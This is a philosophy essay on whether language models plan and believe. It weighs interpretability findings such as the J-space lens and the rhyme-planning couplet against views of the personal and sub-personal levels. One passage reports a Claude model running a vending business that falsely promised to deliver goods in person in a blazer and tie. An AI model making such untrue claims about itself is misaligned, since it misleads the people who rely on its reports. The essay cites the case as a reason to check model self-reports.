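They also list other limits: the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, some of its readouts make no sense to them, and they don't know how information enters the J-space. For anyone interested in beliefs, the most serious limit is that a readout is a list of words that doesn't show how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs or to the question of whether they do. So we can't tell from the lens which propositional attitude, if any, the words belong to.

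### Replication and criticism

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he reports replicating the Anthropic paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and he thinks the J-space roughly approximates it. He has no strong view on the comparison with a global workspace.

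The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he objects to basing the whole method on what a model can verbalize, and calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a summary of the dispute, quotes his complaint that the researchers dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability. Hoel also points out that an older method, which applies the model's last step directly to its middle layers, finds much of the same structure.

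Hoel's objection is weaker if the question is about Stich's division. Access is one of Stich's marks, so it is reasonable to start from what a model can report and then ask whether the same states are used in inference. One might still worry that the method guarantees the result, since the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words and the experiments then measure effects on its words. The Spanish texts are good evidence against this. If the swaps worked only because these directions have large effects on output, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" should also have disturbed the Spanish continuation, but it did not.

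Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. Four other contributors, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, accept that some representations are widely accessible but are not yet convinced that these form a unified stream. For example, representations useful for arithmetic and others useful for creative writing might affect the output through separate mechanisms and hardly influence one another.

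Their doubt is about integration. Stich described beliefs as forming a single integrated subsystem, so a collection of reportable states that didn't interact would not meet his standard. The hidden-step experiments show that some J-space contents lead to others, but only along short paths that the question sets up. They don't show that almost any content can combine with almost any other, as Ana's belief about the train can.

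### The rhyme word under an identity claim

Lycan's and Fodor's identity claims were mainly about beliefs and desires, but one can extend them to plans. The linking premise would then be that a system plans to do something if it has a representation of doing it that is accessible, integrated with its other attitudes, and used as a plan. The last condition is needed because a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit" could also be accessible and integrated. If researchers found a representation in a language model that met all three conditions, the model would have a person-level plan. They would not need to show anything further about the whole model, because on this premise having the plan consists in having such a representation.

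The premise also explains why a legal department's secret plan to sue isn't the company's plan. The directors can't consult it, and nobody else in the company can take it into account. Likewise, the rest of a model can't use an isolated state. Such a state might control the end of a line as reliably as the rules of grammar control Ana's word order, but it wouldn't show that the model has a person-level plan. It wouldn't rule one out either, since the model could have another, accessible state with the same content.

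It is unclear whether the rhyme word is accessible. The best evidence that it is comes from a couplet in the workspace study, which begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". They made the swap at every position, so it could have changed the last word directly. But the change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the representation of the ending also affected the choice of an earlier word. Nanda's interpretation is that the model worked out which word would most naturally come before the rhyme.

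That places the rhyme word in the J-space for this couplet, but it doesn't show that the model could have reported the word or reasoned with it. Unlike "spider", a hidden step that the model never wrote down, "fight" was a word it was about to write. The lens detects a readiness to say a word now or later, so we would expect it to show an upcoming rhyme whether or not the model could use that rhyme for anything else. We also can't assume the result holds for the carrot couplet, which came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and whose "rabbit" features Lindsey and colleagues found by a different method. In the newer study, only a small fraction of the features found by a related method aligned with the J-space.

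A more direct test would be to interrupt the model after the first line and ask which word it is going to end on. A correct answer alone would prove little, because the question might prompt the model to choose a rhyme on the spot, much as a question about pupils would make Hess's subjects look again. So researchers would need to swap "fight" for "light" only at positions before the question and see whether the answer changed. In a similar experiment, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "lightning" into the J-space while the model read a prompt, and the model named lightning when asked what thought it had detected. To test integration, researchers could ask for the first letter of the planned word, or whether the ending would suit a lullaby. If the swap changed these answers as well as the line, the rhyme word would have both of Stich's marks. If it changed only the line, the word would be more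 like the mismatch between Julesz's dot patterns, which affects what people see but which they can't report or reason about.

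## What mental ascriptions require of the mechanisms inside

Suppose researchers interrupted a language model after the first line of a couplet and found that it could name the rhyme word it was going to use and reason with it. A follower of Fodor could say that the researchers had found the model's plan. Hornsby would say that they had found, at most, something that makes planning possible. To argue about who is right, the two sides need a way to distinguish the personal level from the sub-personal level that doesn't already favour one of them.

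### Sorting statements by their open subject matter

Danzer's method of sorting statements by what they are openly about could provide a way to tell personal-level statements from sub-personal ones. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* arrives at this method by rejecting several simpler tests. Classifying statements in mental language as personal-level and statements in scientific language as sub-personal fails because "a circuit in the model plans the rhyme" uses a mental word but is about a circuit. Classifying statements by grammatical subject also fails, because some statements about a person's inner structure have the person as their subject. A special clause could cover these statements, but Danzer objects that they presumably have something in common with statements about parts, and that the definition should use this common feature.

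What they have in common is their subject matter. But if we simply sort statements by what they are about, we have trouble with pairs like the following:

- Paul believes that snow is white.
- Some internal state of Paul has the content "snow is white" and plays the role of a belief.

Some functionalists think these two statements mean the same thing. If they are right, each statement is about both Paul's mind and his internal organization, so each belongs to both levels. We would have to settle whether functionalism is true before we could sort the statements by level.

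This is why Danzer requires a statement to be "transparently" about its subject matter. A statement is transparently about something if this is obvious to anyone who fully understands the statement and has the concept of that thing. For example, someone could understand "There is water in the glass", and know what hydrogen and oxygen are, without having learned that water consists of them, so the statement, though transparently about water, is not transparently about hydrogen and oxygen. Similarly, "Paul believes that snow is white" is not transparently about Paul's internal organization, even if functionalism is true.

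So a personal-level statement is transparently about a person's mental events (including states and processes) or intentional actions, and a sub-personal one about parts or internal organization. If we let "person" cover any whole system, we can sort statements about the couplet experiment too:

| Statement | What it is transparently about | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "The model planned to end the line on 'rabbit'." | A plan of the whole model | Personal |
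| "The 'rabbit' features were active at the newline." | Parts of the model | Sub-personal |
| "The model engaged in latent planning." | Internal causes of the model's output | Sub-personal |
| "The 'rabbit' features realized the model's plan." | A plan of the whole model and parts of the model | Mixed |

The statement about latent planning is about the model's insides, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition makes clear. Readers who don't know the definition can easily misread the statement, because its subject is the whole model and it contains the word "planning".

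A personal-level statement need not be true. "The model planned to end the line on 'rabbit'" can be about a plan even if the model had none, just as a statement can be about Pegasus although Pegasus doesn't exist.

The definition has some odd results. For example, it classes "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" as sub-personal, although the calf seems to have little to do with his mind. Danzer accepts this because a definition that left out calves would have to say which parts of the body matter to the mind, and philosophers disagree about that.

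They also disagree about what counts as mental. Galen Strawson has argued that all mental states are conscious, so a belief isn't a mental state while the person who holds it is thinking of something else. Danzer suggests avoiding this dispute by using the standard textbook list of sensations, beliefs, emotions, decisions and so on, and anything similar enough. This helps with AI because someone who is sure that language models have no experiences can agree that "The model planned the rhyme" is a personal-level statement and then argue that it is false.

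### Thin and thick versions

Danzer's definition is thin, meaning it leaves open how the levels are related. A thick definition includes a disputed theory of that relation. For example, philosophers often say that everyday psychology works at the personal level and computational psychology at the sub-personal level. José Bermúdez and Martin Davies say this to introduce a question about how the two are related. When McDowell and Hornsby say it, they also mean that everyday psychology is independent of computational psychology and can't be reduced to it.

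Thick versions make it hard to agree even on examples, a problem that a thin version avoids. If rational norms govern personal-level explanation by definition, anyone who doubts, as Fodor did, that everyday explanations depend on such norms must also doubt that those explanations are personal-level.

But we can't tell from a thin distinction what follows from what. "Ana's sister has a son" is explicitly about her sister and "Ana is an aunt" is about Ana, yet the first implies the second. "Ana's sister has a job" doesn't imply that Ana has one. The subject matter changes in both cases, so the change alone doesn't determine whether the inference is good.

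Features are sub-personal and plans are personal, but that is only a difference in subject matter. Anyone who dismisses the couplet experiment on this ground also needs a theory like Hornsby's and an argument for that theory. Danzer is equally suspicious of quick arguments that the distinction is useless, since they would have to show that no true and important claim about the mind depends on it.

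### Rival answers to the interface problem

Bermúdez and Davies use the distinction to introduce the interface problem, which is the problem of how personal-level explanations relate to sub-personal ones. It differs from the mind-body problem, which is about what minds are and whether they are physical. Davidson and Hornsby, for example, agree that explanations by reasons are irreducible but disagree about whether a thought is a physical event.

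According to *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, Bermúdez distinguishes three models of the relation in his 2005 textbook on the philosophy of psychology:

- **Autonomist.** Explanations by reasons stand on their own and don't need support from the brain sciences. The couplet experiment then shows only what enables a model to rhyme.
- **Functionalist.** What we ascribe to a person corresponds to the functions of the person's parts. Some functionalists take a capacity apart, as Baddeley and Hitch did with working memory. Others, like Fodor, expect inner symbols to mirror a person's thoughts, and they would look for a state in the model that has the content of a plan and does the work of one.
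- **Co-evolutionary.** Everyday concepts and scientific theories develop together and can change each other. Experiments on language models might then lead us to split the concept of a plan in two, as Dennett did with awareness.

Drayson thinks that only functionalists face the interface problem. In her view, autonomists are really using Sellars's distinction between reasons and causes, so they and the functionalists are answering different questions. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* replies that both sides share a neutral understanding of the two levels and offer competing accounts of how the levels are related.

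The reply seems right if the distinction is thin. Hornsby and Fodor could agree on how to sort all four statements in the table and still disagree about whether facts about features could ever amount to a plan. Hornsby says they could not, which answers the question just as "They aren't" answers the question of how two wedding guests are related. Some autonomists reserve "personal-level" for explanations that give reasons, but plans count as personal-level in that sense too, so the two sides still disagree about plans.

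### Davies on requirements without reduction

A philosopher can agree with Hornsby that mental facts don't reduce to facts about mechanisms and still hold that mental facts require certain mechanisms. Davies calls this position "interaction without reduction" in *Persons and their underpinnings* (2000). He thinks we can make downward inferences, from a personal-level statement to a conclusion about the mechanisms inside. But he also thinks there are upward explanatory gaps, because sub-personal notions alone don't give an illuminating account of what it is to think or believe.

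Similarly, a genuine banknote must have a watermark, so a note without one is fake. But a watermark doesn't prove that a note is genuine, because a good forgery also has one. Even a detailed account of the paper and ink wouldn't settle the question, because it leaves out whether the central bank issued the note.

In later work that Drayson quotes, Davies makes a modest downward inference. He assumes that if a person consciously thinks something, some state that can figure in sub-personal psychology has the same content. *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (Davies 2004) discusses a bolder inference, a largely non-empirical argument that thinking requires a language of thought. A simple argument of this kind might begin with Ana, who can think that Ben admires Carl and that Carl admires Ben, and who draws similar conclusions from both thoughts because both are about admiring. If that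 is why she draws them, something inside her must be at work in both cases. An inner symbol for admiring would meet that requirement.

If this argument is good, Ana can learn something about her brain just by noticing that she thinks, which seems too easy. The argument also carries a risk, because if neuroscientists found that brains contain no such symbols, we would have to conclude that nobody thinks. Hornsby avoids the risk by denying that the mechanism has to share the order in a person's thinking. Davies could reduce it by requiring less, for instance only that the two inferences have a common cause, whether or not that cause looks like a symbol. But he can't remove the risk, because any requirement on the mechanism is one that we could discover it doesn't meet.

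Davies rejects the objection that downward inferences appeal only to people who already see persons as mechanisms. According to the objection, the inferences lose their support once we think of persons as conscious, rational agents. A thought experiment suggests that Davies is right.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every opening a judge could type and write one sensible reply to each, perhaps the one a particular aunt would give. Then they list everything the judge could type next, write a reply to each of those, and continue until they have covered an hour. After each message from the judge, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply.

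Nobody could build this machine. A keyboard with 50 characters allows about 10¹⁷⁰ possible openings of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. But since the question is what thinking is, it may be enough that we can imagine the machine. It would converse as well as the aunt, yet it seems to do no more thinking than a jukebox, because the programmers did the thinking when they wrote the table.

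A smaller table could produce couplets. For the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it might contain the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", which a poet wrote years earlier. The table's output would match Claude 3.5 Haiku's word for word, but we would say that the poet, not the table, planned the rhyme.

The table's problem is that the ending has no effect on the words before it, even though the whole line is stored before the machine prints any of it. If someone changed "rabbit" to "habit" in the table, the machine would print "His hunger was like a starving habit". In the couplet experiment, by contrast, suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line. This suggests that if a system composes a line to reach a planned ending, its representation of the ending must affect its choice of earlier words.

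The requirement doesn't apply to every plan. If Ana recites a toast that her brother wrote, she may fully intend to end on "night", although that word had no effect on her choice of the words before it. But it is plausible for composing a line, and it gives us a valid argument:

1. If the table composed the line so as to reach a planned ending, its representation of the ending affected the earlier words.
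2. Nothing in the table had that effect.
3. So the table didn't compose the line so as to reach a planned ending.

The second premise is about the mechanism, and the conclusion is about the whole machine. The corresponding argument for Claude 3.5 Haiku fails because the effect of its "rabbit" features on the earlier words isn't enough to show that it had a plan, just as a watermark isn't enough to show that a banknote is genuine. So facts about an inner mechanism can show that a claim about a system's mind is false, even if they could never show that one is true.

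Someone who believes that having a mind is just a matter of behaving in certain ways could insist that Block's machine thinks. But suppose Ana found out that a friend she had written to for years was a lookup table like Block's. She would probably stop wondering what her friend thought of her and start wondering who had written the entries. She could react this way without any theory about mechanisms, which counts against the objection to Davies.

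Hornsby could agree that the table doesn't think, but say this is because it isn't a rational agent, and that looking inside is only how we find this out. Davies would say that thinking partly consists in, or at least requires, the right internal organization. On either view, Ana would have learned from the mechanism that she was wrong to explain the replies by a friend's reasons.

Experiments have shown that language models don't work like Block's table. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", a model's answers to several different questions changed. In a lookup table, each answer would be a separate entry, and someone would have to change them one by one. This removes one reason for denying that language models think, but it doesn't show that they do.

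### Whether describing the mechanism makes talk of a mind redundant

Many people argue that a language model doesn't think because it just predicts the next token, or just multiplies matrices. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls one common form of this reasoning the architectural redundancy argument: once we have a complete description of the algorithm, a description in mental terms is superfluous.

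Shevlin replies with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels. In human temperature sensing, the computational level describes the task, which is detecting when it is too hot or too cold. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, which compares signals from cells that respond to warmth with signals from cells that respond to cold. The implementational level describes the physical parts, such as the nerves that run from the skin to the spinal cord. None of these descriptions makes the others redundant. Cognitive scientists hope to describe human thinking at these levels too, so if a full account of a system's mechanism ruled out its having a mind, a full account of ours would also rule out our having one.

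This is a good answer to the redundancy argument, but it doesn't show that language models have minds. A thermostat also has a task, a procedure and physical parts, and few people think it has beliefs. As Shevlin notes, Marr's scheme contains no psychological level, so we need some other reason to add one. Shevlin also sets aside whether language models are conscious and whether their internal states represent anything in a demanding sense. Critics who deny on those grounds that models have minds can therefore accept everything he says about Marr.

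Block's table helps explain what is wrong with the quick argument. The table's mechanism counts against its having a mind because it does not meet a plausible requirement on thinking, not because we can describe it completely. To reach the same conclusion from matrix multiplication, a critic would have to show that nothing that works by multiplying matrices could meet the requirements for thinking. Pointing out that a model predicts the next token helps even less, because this describes what the model produces at each step, not how it produces it. In the couplet experiment, the model produced the line one token at a time and was already preparing its last word when it began.

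Shevlin agrees with the critics that facts about mechanisms sometimes matter. He calls a mental concept deep if it applies only to systems with a certain kind of mechanism, and shallow if it depends less on what is inside. His example of a fairly deep concept is mental imagery. By some estimates, around 4% of people report little or no mental imagery. Yet they do well on many tasks that other people solve with images, such as working out how an object would look when rotated, though they tend to be slower but more accurate. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have an unusual kind of it, because imagery involves using the brain's visual machinery when there is nothing to see.

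Nausea is deep for similar reasons, so a chatbot that complains of feeling sick is almost certainly wrong. Shevlin calls such facts about mechanisms "spoilers", and thinks belief and desire are shallow enough to escape most of them. He largely accepts the objection that this is only about words. We say that aeroplanes fly but don't usually say that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing about submarines from this. But he thinks the everyday words still matter, because a person who asks whether an AI companion understands her wouldn't necessarily be satisfied with a technical report.

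Whether someone planned seems to depend on the order of events inside her, though apparently not on whether those events take place in neurons or in chips. Two people could speak the same couplet, but if one chose the last word in advance and the other found it at the last moment, only the first planned the rhyme. This makes claims about plans easier to refute than claims about beliefs would be if having a belief depended only on behavior. Block's table suggests that beliefs also depend partly on inner mechanisms, since it would talk exactly like someone who had beliefs, apparently without having any.

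Shevlin takes more seriously an argument about what language models write about themselves. People constantly write about their plans and feelings, and models learn from this writing, so we would expect a model to produce sentences like "I was leading up to the rabbit" whether or not it had planned anything. Marr's levels don't answer this argument, because it concerns how the model came to produce the sentence. Children also learn to talk about their minds from other people, but Shevlin points out that, unlike language models, they do so while dealing with the world and the people in it.

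Models sometimes describe themselves in ways that can't be true. In 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small vending business in its offices, and Claude promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A false claim like this shows that the model's claims about its plans need checking, though not that they are false. Researchers could, for instance, swap the rhyme word inside the model before asking what it had planned.

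## Whether the personal level marks a real division in the mind

Hornsby, Fodor and Davies disagree about how the personal level relates to mechanisms, but they all assume it exists. Mason Westfall thinks it exists only because of how people ordinarily understand each other. Robert Rupert thinks it doesn't exist. Marko Jurjako and Sam Wilkinson ask what the distinction is useful for.

### What beliefs, moods and skills have in common

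A round patch that is light at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. People see a bump because their visual systems assume that light comes from overhead. Ana also believes that light usually comes from overhead, but her visual system doesn't rely on that belief. In some illusions, the visual system even reaches a result that the viewer knows is false. So two states in Ana have much the same content, but only the belief seems to be hers. In *Constructing Persons*, Westfall asks what this difference consists in.

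The things that seem to be Ana's include beliefs, desires, headaches, moods, skills, preferences and character traits, so it is hard to say what makes them all hers. Westfall calls the task of accounting for this variety the plurality problem. Consciousness might be what makes a headache hers, but she can be an extrovert without being conscious of it. Stich's marks of belief don't fit skills, since it makes little sense to ask whether a skill is available as a premise for reasoning. Rational norms don't obviously cover everything on the list either, because Ana needs no reason to prefer vanilla to chocolate.

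Functionalists could analyse each kind separately, as Fodor did with belief. David Velleman proposes that a movement is an action if something that plays the role of the agent causes it in the right way. Peter Carruthers proposes that a state is conscious if the mind makes it available to many other systems. Westfall grants that all these analyses may be correct. Together they would give us a long list of roles, but even a complete list wouldn't explain why it includes these roles and not the role of the visual system's assumption.

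Westfall proposes that a psychological kind is personal if it corresponds to a kind that folk psychology recognizes. Folk psychology is our everyday capacity to understand one another, and many researchers now think it includes much more than attributing beliefs and desires. People also rely on character traits, stereotypes and features of the situation, and they use this understanding to influence and cooperate with others as well as to predict them. If folk psychology determines what is personal and recognizes many kinds of thing, we should expect the personal level to be varied.

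Westfall calls this view constructionism and compares it with a view about money. A piece of metal is a dime because a mint produced it in a certain way, but that makes it a dime only because people accept certain rules. The philosopher Brian Epstein says that the facts about production ground the fact that it is a dime, while people's acceptance of the rules anchors it. For Westfall, folk psychology anchors the personal level, but it does so as a fact about how human minds work, not as something people have agreed on. Personal states can be as real as money, but both differ from water, because whether something is water depends on its chemistry and not on how people think about it.

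Drayson applies the distinction first to kinds of explanation. She objects to contrasting personal states with sub-personal ones if beliefs just are computational states. Westfall replies that even if every personal state is a sub-personal state, most sub-personal states are not personal, so we can still tell the personal ones apart, just as we can tell squares from other rectangles. He therefore applies the distinction first to states, and counts an explanation as personal if it cites kinds found in folk psychology.

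### States that become personal

Implicit attitudes are a difficult case for Westfall. Psychologists have argued that people have attitudes, for example towards social groups, that influence their behavior even when they would sincerely deny having them. Such attitudes plausibly belong to the person. But if psychologists discovered them only recently, it seems folk psychology didn't already recognize them.

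Edouard Machery thinks implicit attitudes are traits, sets of dispositions to act, attend and think in certain ways. If so, folk psychology already had a place for them. Neil Levy thinks they are a new kind of state, which has content but doesn't combine freely with other thoughts as beliefs do. Westfall says that if Levy is right, implicit attitudes have been becoming personal as more people use the idea to understand each other.

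A critic may object that these attitudes would have been Ana's even if nobody had ever thought of them. Westfall answers that we would normally judge such an imagined case by our own folk psychology, which makes the attitudes hers. They would not be hers by the standards of the people in the imagined case, but he sees no reason to think it is a mistake to read the case that way.

That deals with the imagined case, but it creates a difficulty for his claim that implicit attitudes have become personal. If we also judge the past by our present folk psychology, implicit attitudes were always personal. They became personal only if we judge each period by its own standards, which is the kind of reading he considers less natural. People who learn about implicit attitudes also tend to think they have discovered something that was already true of them. Westfall can account for that thought, but only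 by giving up the more natural reading of his claim.

### Who decides whether a feature is a plan

Plans easily pass Westfall's test, since people constantly explain each other's behavior by their plans. But the test applies to kinds of state, so it shows that plans are personal without showing that the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a plan. To be a plan, the feature would have to meet whatever conditions folk psychology sets for plans, just as a piece of metal has to meet the conditions for being a dime.

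The feature's early activity and its effect on the middle of the line are some evidence that it meets them. But we also expect someone with a plan to have settled on something, and "habit" was still a candidate at the newline. It would help to know whether the model would keep to "rabbit" if a user tried to distract it.

Westfall treats folk psychology as a cognitive system that scientists can study, much as they study early vision. They could therefore investigate what people require of a plan, and no individual gets to decide those requirements. A poll in which most users said chatbots plan wouldn't settle the question, because some of them might be speaking loosely. Westfall thinks that even "Noam digests" may be loose talk, although "Noam perceives" is not.

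Folk psychology may also vary between cultures. Westfall accepts that what is personal could then be relative or indeterminate, but only if the cultures recognize different kinds of state, as they would if one of them never explained behavior by beliefs. A difference in how readily people in two countries say that a machine plans wouldn't meet that condition.

Westfall's treatment of implicit attitudes has the odd consequence that a kind of state in language models could become personal without any change inside the models. Suppose users came to explain what chatbots write by "latent plans", in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, as routinely as they explain a friend's remarks by her mood. Latent plans would then be a folk kind, and so personal. But a model still wouldn't have a plan in the sense that Ana had one. So even if Westfall is right about what makes a kind personal, showing that a state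 in a model is personal doesn't necessarily show that it is a plan.

### Rupert's case against the personal level

Ana is crossing a glass walkway high above a canyon. She believes that the glass will hold, but she hesitates before each step. The philosopher Tamar Gendler explains this kind of hesitation by what she calls an alief, an automatic state that combines how things look with a feeling and an urge to act. Ana's belief keeps her walking and her alief slows her down, so we need both to explain how she crosses.

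In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert concludes that the mind has no separate personal level and describes it as "flattened from above". He argues that the best models of intelligent behavior often combine factors that philosophers usually assign to the personal level, such as beliefs and memories of one's own life, with factors usually assigned to the sub-personal level. A model's success doesn't depend on sorting these factors into two groups. Rupert mentions Gendler's idea that beliefs and aliefs work "alongside" one another as a forerunner of his own view.

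The Stroop task illustrates how a mixed model can work. People see the word "red" printed in green ink and have to name the ink colour. They are slower than when the word and the ink match, because they can't help reading the word. In 1990 Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland simulated this with a network in which one pathway processes the word and another processes the ink colour. The word pathway has stronger connections because it has had more training. Another set of units represents the task and makes the relevant pathway more responsive.

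The task units correspond to something a person knows she is trying to do, but she has no access to the strength of the connections. Both affect how strongly other units respond, and their combined effect determines how long the answer takes. Labeling the task units "personal" and the connections "sub-personal" wouldn't improve the model's predictions.

Rupert considers several marks of the personal level that philosophers have proposed, including consciousness, a first-person perspective and belonging to the whole organism or person. Like Danzer, he doubts that grammar is a reliable guide. Psychologists report how many people took part in an experiment and which results came from whom, but Rupert argues that keeping track of whole people in this way doesn't commit them to a level of reality that philosophers can investigate by reflection alone.

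He still thinks the best models will probably include beliefs, desires and conscious states. These may differ in important ways from the states of early vision, but a difference in causal properties isn't enough to create a level. Solids and gases, for example, have different causal properties without belonging to different levels of nature.

Hornsby could accept all this about causal models, because she thinks personal-level explanation has a different purpose. Rupert admits that a thoroughgoing opponent of naturalism may not care how cognitive scientists build their models. He is arguing against the many philosophers who want their account of the mind to fit the sciences but still rely on a separate personal level. His argument therefore has little force against Hornsby, unless she also claims that explanations by reasons succeed by scientific standards.

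Rupert can call a model "mixed" without undermining his conclusion, even though the word implies that we can tell the model's ingredients apart. He allows that there may be coherent ways to draw the distinction. He could accept one based on subject matter, such as the definition in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, and still deny that it marks a separate level. He rejects the idea that we can learn substantial truths about the personal level without studying the causes of behavior.

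That would weaken some arguments that AI models have plans and some that they don't. For example, Rupert would deny that thinking about a lookup table can show that a planned ending must affect the earlier words. Scientists would have to find out whether a concept of planning with this requirement explains more than one without it.

### "Plan" as one factor in a causal model

If Rupert is right that there is no separate personal level, researchers have to ask whether the best causal account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets includes a plan. They don't have to get from a mechanism to a person-level plan. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Rupert argues that science vindicates something from common sense only if it appears in a significant range of the best models, and that scientists should choose those models by normal scientific criteria, not because they fit a theory of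 persons.

The "rabbit" feature clearly belongs in an account of the carrot couplet, but it is less clear that the concept of a plan does. We can already explain a good deal by saying that a feature for the last word was active at the newline and promoted "like". "Plan" would add something only if it described a pattern that this explanation leaves out. Perhaps the model prepares for a rhyme, the last step of a proof and the end of a story in similar ways, and reacts similarly when something interferes. One concept would then help explain many kinds of behavior. If each task depended on a different, unrelated mechanism, "plan" would be little more than a shared label for those mechanisms.

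The answer could also differ between models. A plan would explain more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in Jacopin's four small models, which showed almost no early control of the rhyme.

Rupert can still distinguish a company's plan to sue from a plan that exists only in its legal department, by treating the difference as causal. The directors' plan affects the budget, the press office and what the company tells its supplier, while the department's secret plan affects only the department. For a language model, researchers could ask how many other processes the representation of the rhyme word influences, without asking whether it belongs to a higher level.

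### What the distinction is for

Jurjako and Wilkinson (2025), in *The personal and the subpersonal*, begin with the disagreement between Westfall and Drayson over whether the distinction applies to states or to explanations. This disagreement makes it hard to judge whether the distinction is useful, and they propose a pragmatist approach. Pragmatists judge an idea by what people can do with it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) states a strong version of pragmatism, in which a distinction with no conceivable practical consequence doesn't reflect a real problem.

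Wilkinson had already applied pragmatism to explanation in *Levels and kinds of explanation* (2014), which treats explanations as answers to questions. On this view, two explanations compete directly only if they answer the same question, and personal and sub-personal explanations answer different questions. He gave a talk on the distinction under the name "interrogative pragmatism" at a 2024 workshop in Rijeka.

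Even when two questions don't contradict each other, their assumptions can conflict. After a plane crash, one person might ask who was to blame, and another might ask what kind of weather caused it. The first question assumes that someone was to blame. If the weather alone brought the plane down, that question can't be correctly answered by naming someone. Similarly, "What was the model's reason for ending on 'rabbit'?" assumes that the model had a reason, whereas "Which features led to 'rabbit'?" does not.

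People describe language models for many purposes, and talk of plans suits only some of them. *Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of someone running towards a bus stop. If we assume that she wants to catch the bus, her behavior makes sense, and we can predict that she will wave to the driver. Someone writing a poem with a language model might likewise assume that it is working towards the word "rabbit" and expect a comparison that leads up to it. The aim of understanding and predicting the text favors saying that the model has a plan, but gives no reason to call a particular internal state the plan, since the user can't see any of those states.

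A researcher who monitors a model during a long task has more reason to describe it as having a plan, because she wants to predict what it will do. Suppose she reads its internal activity and finds a state that represents a goal, and the model looks for another route whenever something blocks the first one. Calling this state the model's plan would help her predict what the model will do in situations she hasn't tested. An engineer who only wants to change the last word of a couplet gains nothing from the word "plan", because knowing which feature to suppress is enough.

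Another purpose is assigning responsibility. Bošnjak and Jurjako (2026), who discuss psychiatric evidence in criminal trials, note that the law relies on folk-psychological concepts to determine responsibility, while psychiatry studies behavior in cognitive and neurobiological terms. If a model wrote a defamatory poem, a court might want to know whether the user or anyone else had planned the insult. Calling the plan the model's own could help to distinguish it from the user's.

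But the company that built the model might also find this description useful because it could make the company seem less responsible, and that is no reason to believe it. Block's lookup table raises a similar problem. Treating the table as a thoughtful friend would help us predict its replies, although it apparently doesn't think. If usefulness were all that mattered, we would have to say that the table thinks whenever saying so was useful.

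Wilkinson's version has a better answer, because it lets our purposes determine which question we ask but not what the answer is. The company can ask what the model planned, but the question is appropriate only if the model had a plan. The pragmatist view explains why people might want to know about a model's plans, but to find out whether it has any, we also need a theory of what having a plan requires. Fodor and Hornsby disagree about this.

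A pragmatist could instead treat plans as useful fictions. Jurjako (2025), in *Higher-order motivational constructs as personal-level fictions*, suggests this for some of the general motives that psychologists cite, such as a need for competence that might explain why someone practises the piano. Jurjako was responding to the psychologists Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach, who think such motives result from many computational processes and don't cause those processes. "The need for competence" might then be a convenient summary of what the processes do. A language model's plan could be a fiction of this kind if many unrelated processes happened to produce well-prepared endings. The carrot couplet is a less suitable case, because much of the preparation can be traced to a few identifiable features.

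### Facts about the model, our concepts and our purposes

If engineers retrained Claude 3.5 Haiku so that the ending of a line no longer influenced the words before it, people who hold any of the three positions would have reason to reconsider whether the model plans its rhymes. The concept of planning might no longer fit the model, explain its behavior or help predict it.

Suppose the model stays the same but people change how they think about minds. On Westfall's view, this could change which of the model's states are personal. Rupert would say that the couplet still has the same causes, although people might now call different causes "plans". A pragmatist would ask whether the new way of thinking serves people's purposes better than the old one.

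Westfall and Rupert have no reason to change their answers if only our purposes change. A pragmatist who cares only about usefulness might say that the model has a plan when we are monitoring it and none when we are editing its poems. On Wilkinson's view of explanation, we would be asking a different question when our purposes changed, and the answer to the earlier question would still depend on what the model was like.

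## The argument from an internal mechanism to a plan of the whole model

If facts about a model determine whether it has a plan, someone should be able to argue from those facts to the plan. Suppose researchers have found an internal state such as the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The argument could go like this:

1. The model has an internal state that represents an outcome and guides the output towards it.
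2. This state plays the role in the system that plans play.
3. Whatever plays that role in a system is that system's plan.
4. The system is a particular whole, such as the trained network, a single conversation or the assistant character.

It follows that this whole has a plan. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Experiments can show that a state guides output and that it behaves as plans do, once someone has said what representing and planning involve. They can't establish the third premise, the linking premise. Which whole to choose is also partly a philosophical question, though experiments can show how far a state's influence extends.

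### Representing an outcome

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions from several theories and argue that language models satisfy all of them. On their account, the models' internal states carry information about the world, help cause behavior, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. The states mirror the structure of what they represent, and they owe their role to a process of selection, here training.

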